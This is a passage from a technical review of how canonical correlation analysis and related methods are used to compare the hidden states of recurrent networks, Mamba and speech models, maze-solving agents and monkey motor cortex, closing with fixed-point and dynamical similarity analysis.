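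The training text could also have affected the ranking. The coarse part-of-speech and topic taggers were trained on Wikipedia articles that were also used to train the language model, while the other taggers were trained on a different collection. Testing those other taggers on text from their own collection generally raised their scores, but not by enough to change the main conclusions. The ranking also changed when Saphra and Lopez used taggers for the current word instead of the next one. The coarse part-of-speech tagger no longer consistently came first, and the fine-grained one was the most similar to the language model.

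They also trained ordinary probes to predict the tags from the language model's layers. The probes' accuracy stayed fairly stable throughout training while the SVCCA scores changed, and from this they concluded that SVCCA is better for studying how learning proceeds. But the probes' flat curve may be correct, because the model had already been trained on 227 million tokens by the first measurement, and the tags may have been as decodable then as they would ever be. The larger changes in the SVCCA scores are useful only if they reflect changes in what the layers encode about the tags.

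### What the state retains of its input

Memory can also be measured with gradients. In *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018) trained a one-layer LSTM with 64-entry embeddings and 256 cells on Penn Treebank. They calculated how much each entry of the cell state would change if an entry of an earlier word's embedding changed slightly. For each delay $\tau$ between the word and the state, they averaged these gradients over the text to obtain a matrix $\bar G_\tau$ and took its SVD. Each singular value measures how strongly the state responds to one direction in the embedding.

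The singular values fell sharply over about the first five words, but some influence remained after more than 20. Memory also became more selective at longer delays. At a delay of 29 words, the largest singular value made up 16% of the total, and 50% in a second model that used fixed embeddings pretrained on a much larger news corpus.

This measure has a close mathematical relation to CCA. Let E contain the embeddings from $\tau$ steps earlier and H the cell states. If the embeddings follow a normal distribution and are independent from step to step, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

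$$\bar G_\tau = \Sigma_{EE}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{EH}$$

These are the regression weights for predicting the state from the embedding. The matrix that CCA decomposes is then

$$K = \Sigma_{HH}^{-1/2}\,\bar G_\tau^{\top}\,\Sigma_{EE}^{1/2}$$

Both methods decompose the same relation, but CCA first removes the scale of the state and of the embedding. Real word embeddings don't meet these conditions, so for language models the formulas are only a guide.

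Even when the formulas hold exactly, a gradient and a correlation measure different things. In the single linear unit, the gradient with respect to the current input is always 1, but that input becomes harder to decode as $a$ rises because older inputs then make up more of the state.

CCA can also give a longer estimate of memory than gradients do when inputs depend on one another. A unit that only copies the current input has a gradient of zero with respect to the previous input, but it can still predict that input if the two are correlated. Words in a text help to predict their neighbours, so CCA can make a language model's memory look longer than it is. Gradients avoid this error, but they don't show whether a decoder could recover an earlier word from the state.

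Verwimp and colleagues also compared classes of words by the largest singular value:

| Word class | Embeddings trained with the model | Embeddings trained in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1.95 | 0.96 |
| Nouns | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Verbs | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| Adjectives | 1.57 | 0.54 |
| Adverbs | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Conjunctions and prepositions | 1.44 | 0.54 |

They describe pronouns as the class the network remembers best. But these values are for a delay of zero, so they measure the immediate response to a word, not how long its influence lasts. Only the order within each column is meaningful, because the two models' embeddings are on different scales. Pronouns come first in both, but nouns drop from second place to last, so the rest of the order depends heavily on the embeddings.

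Verwimp and colleagues followed a single property over time by taking the difference between the average embeddings of two classes and measuring how strongly the state responded to that direction. In the model that learned its own embeddings, the difference between singular and plural nouns affected the current state slightly more than the difference between common and proper nouns did, but the common–proper difference had more effect at longer delays.

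### Speech models and word embeddings

In speech, researchers have used CCA to compare networks with one another and with external embeddings. *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020) compared nine models trained on unlabelled recordings. Some were GRUs, and others were convolutional networks or Transformers, in which each position draws directly on other positions instead of carrying a state forward. Measured by both SVCCA and linear CKA, models with the same training objective were more alike than models with the same architecture.

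Among models trained to predict upcoming sound, a forward-only GRU was more similar to a forward Transformer than to a bidirectional GRU. All the models received the same recordings, which probably raised every similarity score, but that alone would not explain why they grouped by objective.

*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) is the clearest example of comparing a network's internal vectors with an external embedding. It studies wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer with no recurrent hidden state, but the same design would work for a recurrent network. For each spoken word, Pasad et al. averaged a layer's vectors over the word's duration to get one row of the first matrix. The matching row of the second matrix was the word's GloVe embedding, which is learned from which words occur together in written text. They used about 4,800 spoken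 words and computed PWCCA twice, taking the weights from each side in turn, then averaged the two scores.

The similarity to GloVe peaked in layers 7 and 8 of the 12-layer model and layers 14 to 16 of a 24-layer model trained on far more speech. Pasad and colleagues repeated the comparison with embeddings that mainly describe how words sound. In the larger model, the similarity to these embeddings peaked around layers 11 and 18–19 and dipped in between, where the similarity to GloVe was highest. Because the external embeddings stay the same for every layer, differences between the curves must come from the layers.

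The height of the curves is less informative, because chance alone can produce substantial correlations. Layers of the smaller model have 768 features. If the word embeddings have 300 dimensions, a common size, unrelated data with 4,800 independent rows would have a mean squared correlation of 0.16 and a largest correlation of about 0.62. The recordings also contained only about 2,700 different words, so many rows of the embedding matrix were repeats. The correlation expected by chance is roughly the same for every layer of a model, so it can't easily explain where the peaks occur.

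Similarity to GloVe might also reflect which word was spoken rather than its meaning, since each word always has the same embedding. Shuffling the embeddings among the words would test this. As other evidence, Pasad and colleagues report that the GloVe curve had a narrower peak than their measure of word identity, and that in the larger model, layer 15 did best on tests that compare similarities between words with human judgements. Layer 15 beat baselines that used only spelling or sound, but did worse than embeddings trained specifically to capture meaning.

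They also found with CCA that training wav2vec 2.0 further for speech recognition changed its top layers the most, which suggested that those layers were a poor starting point. They therefore reset the top three layers of the smaller model to random weights before training it on ten minutes of transcribed speech, which reduced the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. With ten hours of transcribed speech, the best version of this change made a difference of only 0.4 percentage points.

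*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (2022) turns this kind of check into a general procedure. It ranks layers by their CCA similarity to a property and by their performance on tasks expected to require it, then measures how well the two rankings agree.

### Newer recurrent designs

Mamba updates its state with a linear rule but calculates some of the rule's coefficients from the current input, so what it keeps depends on that input. RWKV averages information from past tokens with weights that decay over time. Both stack many layers, each with its own recurrent state, and pass an output vector much smaller than that state from layer to layer.

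The size of these states makes CCA difficult. According to *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025), each of the 24 layers in a 130-million-parameter Mamba has a main state of 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 values. CCA on one layer would need more than 1.2 million rows at Helmer and colleagues' 50 rows per feature. The paper instead uses auto-encoders, which reconstruct the text from the state, to find which words are lost. Numbers were lost at a significantly different rate from every other word class the paper compared them with, including nouns, verbs and pronouns.

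Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models*, applied CCA to layer outputs. They compared speech models built from Mamba layers with Transformers trained in the same way. They represented speech sounds directly as yes/no columns in the second matrix, whereas Saphra and Lopez used taggers. Similarity to the speech sounds reached about the same high peak in both kinds of model, in or near the last layer, but it started lower and rose more steeply in Mamba. The Mamba models were generally more similar than the Transformers to embeddings of the speaker's voice, so Lin and colleagues conclude that Mamba models capture speaker features more distinctly.

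Their probes only partly support this. Among the larger models that use only past sound, probes on Mamba identified the speaker with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 60.0% for the Transformer. When the models could also use later sound, Mamba scored 68.3% and the Transformer 75.8%. A higher average correlation with a speaker embedding therefore doesn't guarantee better speaker recognition. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

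*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) used linear regression to study small models trained on sequences from a process with five hidden states, where the ideal observer's uncertainty is known at every step. In Mamba, the R² for predicting this uncertainty rose from 0.025 in layer 1 to 0.40 in layer 9. In an LSTM on the same task, a single direction accounted for over 90% of the variance and had almost no correlation with the uncertainty.

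In *Lost in State Space* (2026), probes trained on the final state of a small pretrained Mamba always predicted the most common class. The paper attributes this to the representation collapsing, and also finds that Mamba's sentence vectors are nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. But nearly parallel vectors can still carry information, for instance if each is the same large vector plus a small informative part. CCA would subtract the shared vector and rescale the rest, so it might find a relation that a probe trained on the raw values misses.

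Newer designs also need untrained baselines. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly the final layer's activity spreads over its available directions, on a scale from near 0 to 1. Nine recurrent models, including versions of Mamba and RWKV, averaged 0.27. Replacing many of their weights with random ones raised the average to between 0.65 and 0.71. The same change lowered the Transformers' average from 0.42 to between 0.07 and 0.23. Training therefore seems to concentrate these recurrent models' final activity in fewer directions. SVCCA would probably keep more directions for the randomised recurrent models than for the trained ones, making their mean correlations hard to compare.

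*Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) found that on a simple task, the hidden states of most trained Mamba networks changed over time much like those of an untrained one. The paper suggests that these networks learned mostly by adjusting how they read out the state.

Comparisons between recurrent models and Transformers have also moved away from CCA. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) broke the activity of a small Mamba and a small Transformer into individual features and found no systematic differences between the two models.

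Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, combined layers from an RWKV model and a Transformer, both with 32 layers of width 4,096. They trained an adapter to translate between the two models' layer outputs and left the original weights unchanged. A combination of the Transformer's first 5 layers and RWKV's last 27 answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as RWKV alone. No combination matched the full Transformer, and performance dropped sharply on Wikipedia text, which was unlike the adapter's training data. The paper uses linear CKA and the R² of linear maps only as supporting evidence, because running the combined model directly tests whether one network can use the other's representation.

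## What has the method found in recurrent agents?

An agent's hidden state affects its next move, and so what it observes next. Its E can therefore describe its behaviour as well as its input. Two linked preprints use CCA to test whether an agent's state reflects the path it takes. The maze example used so far comes from *Embodied World Models* (2025). *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) repeats the analysis with video games and a second architecture.

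### Hidden states and images of paths

The 2025 preprint uses 10×10 mazes in which about 30% of the cells are obstacles. In each round of training, an evolution strategy creates 100,000 randomly altered copies of the GRU agent's network, tests them on 200 new mazes, and shifts the weights towards the copies with the shortest final runs. Because its view is narrow, the agent has to explore each new maze before it can find a short route.

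Since paths differ in length, the researchers turn each one into an image of fixed size, 21 × 21 = 441 pixels. A pixel's brightness falls linearly with its distance from the nearest point of the path and reaches zero at a fixed radius, so similar paths give similar images. The image shows where the path went but not the order in which the agent visited the cells, so CCA can't detect information about that order unless the order also affects the path's shape.

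Comparing 128 hidden units with these 441 pixels gave correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 or more for the first 5 to 10 pairs of variates. The researchers conclude that the agent has internalised several spatial factors, such as direction and the shape of detours. They say they did not reduce the dimensionality of either matrix before CCA, although their workflow diagram includes PCA. Both can be true if PCA kept every component.

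### One row per stable cycle

In the 2026 preprint, each row of H represents a whole route. The agent's hidden state carries over between runs. Once the agent settles on a route, it repeats the same moves and sees the same patches of maze in every round, so its input becomes periodic. Suppose each step of the network multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most $\lambda < 1$. If a round takes $T$ steps, two copies of the network that receive the same observations end the round at most $\lambda^T$ times as far apart as they began it. Both copies therefore settle into the same repeating loop of hidden states, called a limit cycle.

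The researchers collect these cycles as follows:

1. Record the agent's observations and actions during one round of a settled route.
2. Start the network from 100,000 random hidden states and feed it the recorded observations over and over for 1,000 steps.
3. Discard any run that does not return to the same hidden state after each round.
4. Keep a cycle only if the network's preferred action matches the recorded action at every step.
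5. Average the hidden states around the cycle to get its centre, which becomes a row of H. The image of the path becomes the matching row of E.

Using one row per route avoids the problem of neighbouring time steps, but it also hides how the state changes along the route.

The experiments cover mazes and Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels. They use GRU and Mamba networks and two training methods, evolution strategies and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first ten correlations were above 0.7 in every setting, each with 20,000 cycles. For the maze GRU, the leading correlations stayed above 0.85 in all 12 combinations of the radius and distance measure used to draw the path images.

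When the researchers plot the leading variates, the hidden states and the path images form nearly identical shapes, with short paths near the middle and long ones further out. They call this a "structural isomorphism". The resemblance adds little evidence beyond the correlations, because CCA computes both sets of coordinates to be as correlated as possible.

Their comparison of distances is better evidence because it requires no fitted weights. They measured the distance between every pair of cycle centres and between the matching pair of path images, then correlated the two lists. The correlation was 0.95 for a Mamba agent in the mazes. In the game Jumper, it was 0.85 for a Mamba agent and 0.75 for a GRU agent. Distances depend mostly on the directions with the most variance, so the networks' strongest activity reflects the layout of the paths, and the CCA result does not depend on amplifying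 a faint signal.

### Are the correlations too high to be chance?

Neither preprint reports held-out canonical correlations. The 2026 algorithm fits the weights and calculates the correlations on the same rows. In the 2025 preprint, "cross-validation" means repeating the whole analysis with other mazes and at other stages of training.

Overfitting probably does not explain the main results. The 2025 preprint gives 4,000 as a typical number of rows. If the rows are independent, chance alone produces a correlation of only about 0.50, and a sample correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.76. The margin over chance is smaller if several rows come from the same run.

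The 2026 agents have between 256 and 512 units. With 512 units, 441 pixels and 20,000 independent rows, the chance limit is 0.30. It would reach 0.7 only if the rows were so dependent on each other that they were equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones. Reducing the columns with PCA, as the 2026 workflow does, lowers the limit further. Held-out correlations would still be useful, particularly if the test rows came from new mazes, but they would probably not be much lower than the in-sample ones.

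### Does matching the actions explain the agreement?

The filter in step 4 biases the result towards agreement between H and E. The starting point and the actions taken determine the path, so the filter keeps only cycles whose hidden states produce the right path when passed through the network's output layer. It rejects most of the cycles the network settles into. The high correlations therefore apply to routes that the network can sustain by itself, and may not apply to its hidden states in general.

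To test how much correlation the actions alone could produce, the researchers built 10,000 artificial cycles for the maze task. For each step of a real path, they drew a random vector and adjusted it until the output layer chose the same action as the trained agent. The same CCA procedure then gave three high correlations followed by a sharp drop, whereas the trained GRU's correlations stayed above 0.7 for more than ten pairs.

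The researchers suggest that the three high correlations reflect the few degrees of freedom needed to code position and action. The way they averaged the vectors explains the number more exactly. Let $m_a$ be the average of the random vectors adjusted to produce action $a$, and let $f_a$ be the fraction of steps on which the agent takes that action. The centre of an artificial cycle is then

$$f_{\text{up}}\,m_{\text{up}} + f_{\text{down}}\,m_{\text{down}} + f_{\text{left}}\,m_{\text{left}} + f_{\text{right}}\,m_{\text{right}} + \text{noise}$$

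The four fractions add up to 1, so only three can vary freely, and the centres differ systematically in three dimensions. These dimensions correlate with the images because, for example, a path with many moves to the right usually extends to the right of its start. Averaging over the cycle raises these correlations by reducing the noise.

Three of the high correlations in a trained maze agent could simply reflect the fact that its state determines its next action. The remaining seven or more need another explanation, and this control rules out both the width of the state and the matching of actions as explanations for them. The control covers only the mazes, and it might give more than three high correlations in Procgen, which has a larger set of actions.

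The control also leaves out the observations. The researchers describe it as an untrained recurrent network, but their algorithm draws a new random vector at every step and uses only the output weights, so no state depends on the previous state or on what the agent sees. The real cycles come from feeding the network the observations along the path. These observations show the walls and obstacles next to the route, and even a recurrent network with random weights would carry some of that information in its state.

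A comparison with an untrained GRU or Mamba that receives the same repeated observations is missing. Such a network would rarely pass the action filter because its output layer is untrained, but its hidden states could be averaged over the same number of steps without the filter. Its weights would also need a suitable scale, because the random GRU in the 2025 preprint might not settle into cycles. Small disturbances typically grew in that network and shrank in the trained GRU.

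Another useful test would be to apply CCA to the cycles that the filter rejected, pairing each with the path that supplied its observations. If the correlations stayed high, they would come largely from the input, whereas a drop would mean that the agreement depends on the network being in a state that can sustain the route.

The 2025 preprint describes its controls in two different ways. The main text reports that correlations stayed near 0.1–0.2 in random networks and in models that retained only the output layer. But the caption for the random network with matched actions describes strong correlations in the first few pairs and a rapid drop from the fourth onwards. The figure of 0.1–0.2 may refer to the later pairs or to a different control. It can't refer to the leading correlations of an ordinary CCA on 4,000 rows, because it is well below the chance limit. It is safer to rely on the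 caption, which agrees with the 2026 result.

### Changing one variate without moving the others

Both preprints also change the hidden state and observe what the agent does, because high correlations do not show that the agent uses the matching directions. Ideally, such an intervention changes one variate and leaves the rest unchanged.

Let $h$ be a hidden state after subtracting the mean of H's rows. Its $i$-th variate has the value $\mathbf{a}_i^\top h$. To set this value to $c$, we move the state along the variate's pattern:

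$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \Sigma_{HH}\,\mathbf{a}_i\,(c - \mathbf{a}_i^\top h)$$

To check the effect on any variate $j$, we apply its weights to both sides:

$$\mathbf{a}_j^\top h_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{a}_j^\top h + (\mathbf{a}_j^\top\Sigma_{HH}\,\mathbf{a}_i)(c - \mathbf{a}_i^\top h)$$

The factor $\mathbf{a}_j^\top\Sigma_{HH}\,\mathbf{a}_i$ is the covariance between variates $j$ and $i$, which is 1 when $j = i$ and 0 otherwise. Variate $i$ therefore becomes $c$, and the others keep their values. To change several variates, we add one such term for each.

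Moving along the weights instead can be very damaging. In the mixed version of the two-signal example, the units are $10a + b + \varepsilon$ and $10a$. The first variate has weights (0, 0.1) and pattern (10, 10), and the second has weights (0.707, −0.707).

| Change to the two units | Change in first variate | Change in second variate |
|---|---|---|
| Along the pattern: (10, 10) | 1 | 0 |
| Along the weights: (0, 10) | 1 | −7.07 |

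Both changes raise the first variate by one standard deviation, but the change along the weights also lowers the second variate by seven, which would put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

#### What the researchers did

The 2026 procedure converts a hidden state into its variates, replaces some of them with random noise, and converts the result back with a pseudo-inverse. If the conversion keeps as many variates as there are units, this is equivalent to applying the formula above to each replaced variate.

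If the conversion keeps fewer variates, the pseudo-inverse returns the shortest vector with the requested values and discards the rest of the original state. In the example, keeping only the first variate and setting it to 1 gives (0, 10), the harmful change in the table. The conversion also loses any components that PCA drops before CCA. The algorithm does not specify how many variates the conversion keeps, how many count as the top ones, or how large the noise is.

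The 2025 preprint describes a looser procedure, in which the researchers typically selected the top 5 to 10 CCA dimensions, or those with the largest variances or gradients, and replaced their values with zeros or noise.

### Keeping or randomising the top variates

The researchers take the hidden state from a stable cycle, when the agent has already learned a good route through the maze. They insert this state, or an altered version of it, at the start of an episode and count the steps until the agent settles on a route.

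| Hidden state at the start | Most common convergence time |
|---|---|
| Zero, as in a normal run | About 250 steps |
| Full state from the stable cycle | About 50 steps |
| Top variates kept, all others randomised | About 50 steps |
| Top variates randomised, all others kept | About 250 steps |

Both preprints report this pattern, with the same peaks, in GRU agents trained on mazes with evolution strategies. The two reports are best counted as one result, since the 2026 histograms may come from the same experiment. The pattern does not extend to the Procgen agents.

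The experiment is good evidence that the top variates carry information the agent can use to skip exploration. Noise in the other variates did not slow the agent down, so the network tolerates at least some random changes. Randomising the top variates made the agent no slower than it is when it starts from zero, which suggests that it lost its knowledge of the route but could still explore normally.

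The 2026 preprint goes further and calls the other dimensions "causally irrelevant for this task". Whether that follows depends on how much of the state's variance the top variates account for. If they accounted for 95%, randomising the others would barely change the state, and the agent should behave almost as if it had received the full state. This is plausible for the maze Mamba, where the high correlation between distances shows that the strongest activity reflects the paths. The researchers could test whether CCA adds anything by keeping the same number of either leading principal components or random directions and comparing the convergence times.

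The claim that the top variates are necessary has a similar gap. If PCA or CCA dropped part of the state during the conversion, that part was missing when the researchers randomised the top variates. The missing part could have held a second copy of the route. Converting a state into variates and back without changing them would show how much the procedure loses. Applying the formula to the original state would avoid the loss.

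A more specific test would replace the agent's top variates with those from a cycle for another route. If the variates encode the route, the agent should try to follow the other route, at least until it meets an obstacle. If it only becomes slower, the variates may encode something less specific, such as whether exploration is over.

### Comparing agents with motor cortex

The maze studies use CCA to compare an agent's state with its behaviour, but CCA can also compare an agent's state with the neural activity of an animal performing a similar task. In *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained 100-unit recurrent networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the position of the hand and the length and speed of each muscle as feedback.

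Some networks learned to reach between many points across the workspace, while others learned only the centre-out task, in which the hand moves from a central point to one of eight surrounding targets. Bu and colleagues reduced each network's activity and recordings from two monkeys' motor cortex to ten principal components, applied CCA, and summarised each spectrum of canonical correlations by the area under its curve.

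On the first three correlations, all the networks matched the monkeys about as well as recording sessions from one monkey matched each other. From the fourth onwards, the networks' correlations were lower. The networks with broad reaching experience matched the monkeys better than those trained only on the centre-out task, and within each group, more varied training gave a closer match. As with the maze control, the first three correlations did not distinguish the systems being compared. Here they may reflect the two coordinates of the target and a time course common to all movements.

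The size of the correlations is hard to interpret. One second of activity at 10-millisecond intervals for eight directions gives about 800 rows, but the researchers smoothed the recordings with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. If the network's activity is equally smooth, these rows are equivalent to only about 64 independent ones by the earlier heuristic, and chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.7. The ranking of the networks is more reliable, because every comparison has the same number of rows and components. But all seven kinds of network were trained, so the ranking does not show how well an untrained controller would do.

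The ranking reversed when two targets appeared at once and the arm had to reach for both in order. Networks trained only on this task matched the monkey's neural activity better than those with broad reaching experience. Bu and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain plans a sequence as a single unit. But the networks trained from scratch could adapt all their weights to hold two targets in memory, while the pretrained networks had frozen recurrent weights and could adjust only the part that processes the task instructions. This difference could also explain the result. Letting the pretrained networks adapt all their weights would separate the two explanations.

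Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, used ten principal components and CCA to align motor cortex activity from different monkeys making the same reaching movements. The 2026 maze preprint proposes that such agreement arises because every individual's activity reflects the geometry of the same physical task. This may also explain the match between agents and animals.

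The maze correlations alone do not establish that the agents' representations agree with each other. Suppose one variate in each of two agents correlates at 0.7 with the same feature of the path. If the parts of the variates that the path does not explain are unrelated, the two variates correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If those parts are negatively correlated, the correlation can be as low as −0.02. With path correlations of 0.9, these values become 0.81 and 0.62. Applying CCA directly to two trained agents on the same routes would measure their agreement, and applying it to an untrained pair would show how much of that agreement comes from shared observations.

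## Do recurrent networks with similar states compute in the same way?

Two agents whose hidden states correlate perfectly can still update those states by different rules. Ordinary CCA can't detect the difference because it treats the rows of H and E as an unordered collection of pairs.

### Why CCA ignores order

Let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of any matrix it multiplies. Its transpose undoes the reordering, so $\Pi^\top\Pi = I$ and

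$$(\Pi H)^\top(\Pi E) = H^\top\Pi^\top\Pi E = H^\top E$$

Reordering the rows of $H$ and $E$ in the same way leaves $H^\top H$, $E^\top E$ and $H^\top E$ unchanged. For centred data, the canonical correlations depend only on these three products, so they do not change either.

Two hypothetical networks, A and B, each have two units and no input. Network A rotates its state by 90° at every step. Network B visits the same four states in a different order and then stops.

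| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

If we take the four distinct states of each network and pair equal states, the two matrices are identical and both canonical correlations are 1. But A could serve as a clock, whereas B eventually stays in one state.

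Pairing the first four rows by time step instead gives correlations of 1 and 0. The 1 is uninformative, because with only four rows at least one correlation has to be 1. Pairing by time adds some information about order but doesn't solve the problem in general, because two networks with different update rules can pass through the same states at the same times if their inputs compensate for the difference.

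### A network that only rotates

The rotating networks that Morcos and colleagues simulated show the opposite case, where states look unrelated but CCA finds them equivalent. Let each row of a matrix $H_t$ hold the state of one run at step $t$. If $R$ is the rotation that the network applies at each step, then

$$H_t = H_0\,(R^t)^\top$$

This is an invertible linear map of the starting states, so all the canonical correlations between $H_0$ and $H_t$ are 1. But with a quarter turn per step, every state has a cosine similarity of 0 with the next state and −1 with the one after that.

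The CCA score is accurate for decoding, because a linear readout can recover any variable from the later states as well as another linear readout can from the starting states. But the score would also be 1 if the network rotated its state by 30° per step, or never changed it.

If the starting states are white, the matrix $K$ that CCA decomposes is a rotation. Its singular values are all 1 whatever the angle, but its eigenvalues, $e^{\pm i\theta}$ for a turn of $\theta$ in two dimensions, depend on the angle. CCA keeps only the singular values, so it loses the part of $K$ that describes how the network's state moves.

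### Thousands of networks trained on the same tasks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked whether different architectures trained on the same task develop the same states, the same dynamics, or both.

The study used four architectures: a simple ("vanilla") recurrent network, the GRU, the LSTM and the UGRNN, which has only an update gate. It combined these with two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of weight regularisation. Training each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points gave 2,880 networks per task, except in the sine-wave task, where it excluded ReLU LSTMs because they did not train well. Every network included in the study had low error.

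| Task | Required output |
|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | The last non-zero pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels |
| Sine wave | A wave whose frequency depends on a constant input |
| Context-dependent integration | The running total of one noisy input, ignoring another, as a context signal directs |

For each pair of networks, they calculated SVCCA, keeping about 95% of the variance, and used one minus the mean correlation as a distance. They then drew maps that placed similar networks close together. On all three tasks, the networks grouped by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. The maps show that the differences were systematic, but not how large they were.

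#### Comparing fixed points

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then compared the networks' *fixed points*. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays at a constant value $x^*$:

$$h^* = f(h^*, x^*)$$

They also counted states that change very slowly compared with the task. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly:

$$h_{t+1} - h^* \approx J\,(h_t - h^*)$$

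Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each unit's next value with respect to every unit's current value. A small deviation along an eigenvector of $J$ shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A pair of complex eigenvalues produces an oscillation.

In the memory task, the networks had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three bits, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them directed the state towards one corner or another after a pulse. An idealised network that stored each bit separately would have two stable values and one unstable value per bit, and therefore 3³ = 27 fixed points.

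To compare networks, the researchers started each network 100 times from a state very close to each of its fixed points and recorded where it ended up. The resulting table of transition probabilities shows which fixed points lead to which others, but not their exact positions or the shape of the paths between them. By this measure, all the architectures had very similar solutions.

Some of that agreement follows from the task. A network that must hold any of eight outputs without further input needs at least eight persistent states. The method also requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% of networks with an unusual number. Those networks' dynamics may have differed most. The pattern of unstable points and transitions is better evidence of a common solution, because the task determines it less directly.

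Results on the other tasks were more mixed. On the sine wave task, each network had one fixed point per input frequency, and its state oscillated around that point at close to the required frequency. The arrangement of these points did not differ systematically between architectures or activation functions, but the oscillation frequencies showed small but systematic differences.

For integration, the fixed points lay approximately along a line, with each position representing a different running total. Their arrangement did not depend strongly on architecture, but it varied with the activation function. Vanilla networks stored the total along one direction with an eigenvalue of 1, while gated networks spread it over many directions with eigenvalues near 1. The eigenvalues must be close to 1 because a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.9 would retain only 4% of an input over the task's 30 steps.

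A vanilla network and a GRU both integrate by moving along a line of fixed points, but they use different numbers of directions to do it. Whether they integrate in the same way therefore depends on the level of description.

#### When an untrained network is the closer match

Results from the integration task also give reason for caution about SVCCA. Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave the task's inputs to trained and untrained vanilla networks. In one example, an untrained tanh network and an untrained ReLU network both correlated more highly with a trained tanh network than a trained ReLU network did. On average across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were more similar to each other than to tanh networks.

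The untrained networks could not do the task, but in this comparison the activation function affected the similarity score more than training did. A researcher who used SVCCA to pick the best model of a brain area might therefore choose a model mostly for its activation function.

### Dynamical similarity analysis

Finding fixed points requires access to the network's update rule, or at least the ability to start it from chosen states. Recordings from a brain allow neither. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in *Beyond Geometry* (2023) to compare dynamics using recorded activity alone. It has three steps:

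1. **Delay embedding.** Join each state to several earlier states to form one long row. With 10 recorded components and 75 delays, each row has roughly 750 entries.
2. **A fitted transition matrix.** Use the SVD to reduce these rows to $r$ coordinates, then fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the coordinates at each step from those at the step before.
3. **Comparison up to rotation.** Find the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the two fitted matrices as similar as possible. The remaining difference is the distance.

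$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C^\top C = I}\;\lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^\top\rVert_F$$

The delays allow a matrix to describe nonlinear dynamics. In theory, linear dynamics can describe any such system exactly if we track enough functions of its state, possibly infinitely many. The linear rule that updates these functions over time is called the Koopman operator. A sequence of past states supplies many such functions, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them, and it can also make up for unrecorded units.

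In step 3, $C$ appears on both sides because a change of coordinates affects the state both before and after a step. No delays are necessary for the two-unit rotating networks. If one network rotates its state by 30° per step and the other by 90°, the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41, although CCA between their states gives correlations of 1. Two networks that rotate by the same angle have a distance of 0.

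#### Results on known systems

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks with 50 units each on the three-bit memory task, again varying the architecture and activation function. They compared DSA with Procrustes analysis, which measures how closely two sets of states match after the best rotation. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture. DSA distances were close to zero for all of them, and a classifier given the DSA distances identified the architecture barely better than chance. The DSA result agrees with the fixed-point results.

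Small distances everywhere could also mean that a method fails to notice differences. Two further experiments argue against this. One used three kinds of simulated system: one with two stable states, one with a line of fixed points and one with a single stable state. Ostrow and colleagues chose the inputs so that the average path over many noisy trials was the same in all three. In the two linear systems, only the deviations from the average then reveal the system's own rule:

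$$x_{t+1} - \bar x_{t+1} = M\,(x_t - \bar x_t) + \text{noise}$$

$M$ shrinks every deviation when there is a single stable state, but when there is a line of fixed points, deviations along it persist. DSA separated the three kinds almost perfectly, whereas Procrustes analysis of the averages could not. The comparison was uneven, because DSA used individual trials and Procrustes analysis used only averages that matched by design. CCA on those averages would fail for the same reason.

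The other experiment used a ring attractor, a network whose stable states form a closed loop, like the directions on a compass. Distorting the ring's shape left the DSA distance between 0.05 and 0.12 on a scale from 0 to π. The researchers also started with a line of stable states and gradually joined its ends into a ring. The DSA distance from the original line stayed near zero until the ring was almost complete, then jumped to nearly π/2.

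#### Settings and cost

The number of delays and the rank $r$ varied considerably between these experiments:

| Experiment | Delays | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | 75 | 100 |
| Systems with matching averages | 100 | 50 |
| Distorting the ring | 10 | 1,000 |
| Turning a line into a ring | 10 | 100 |

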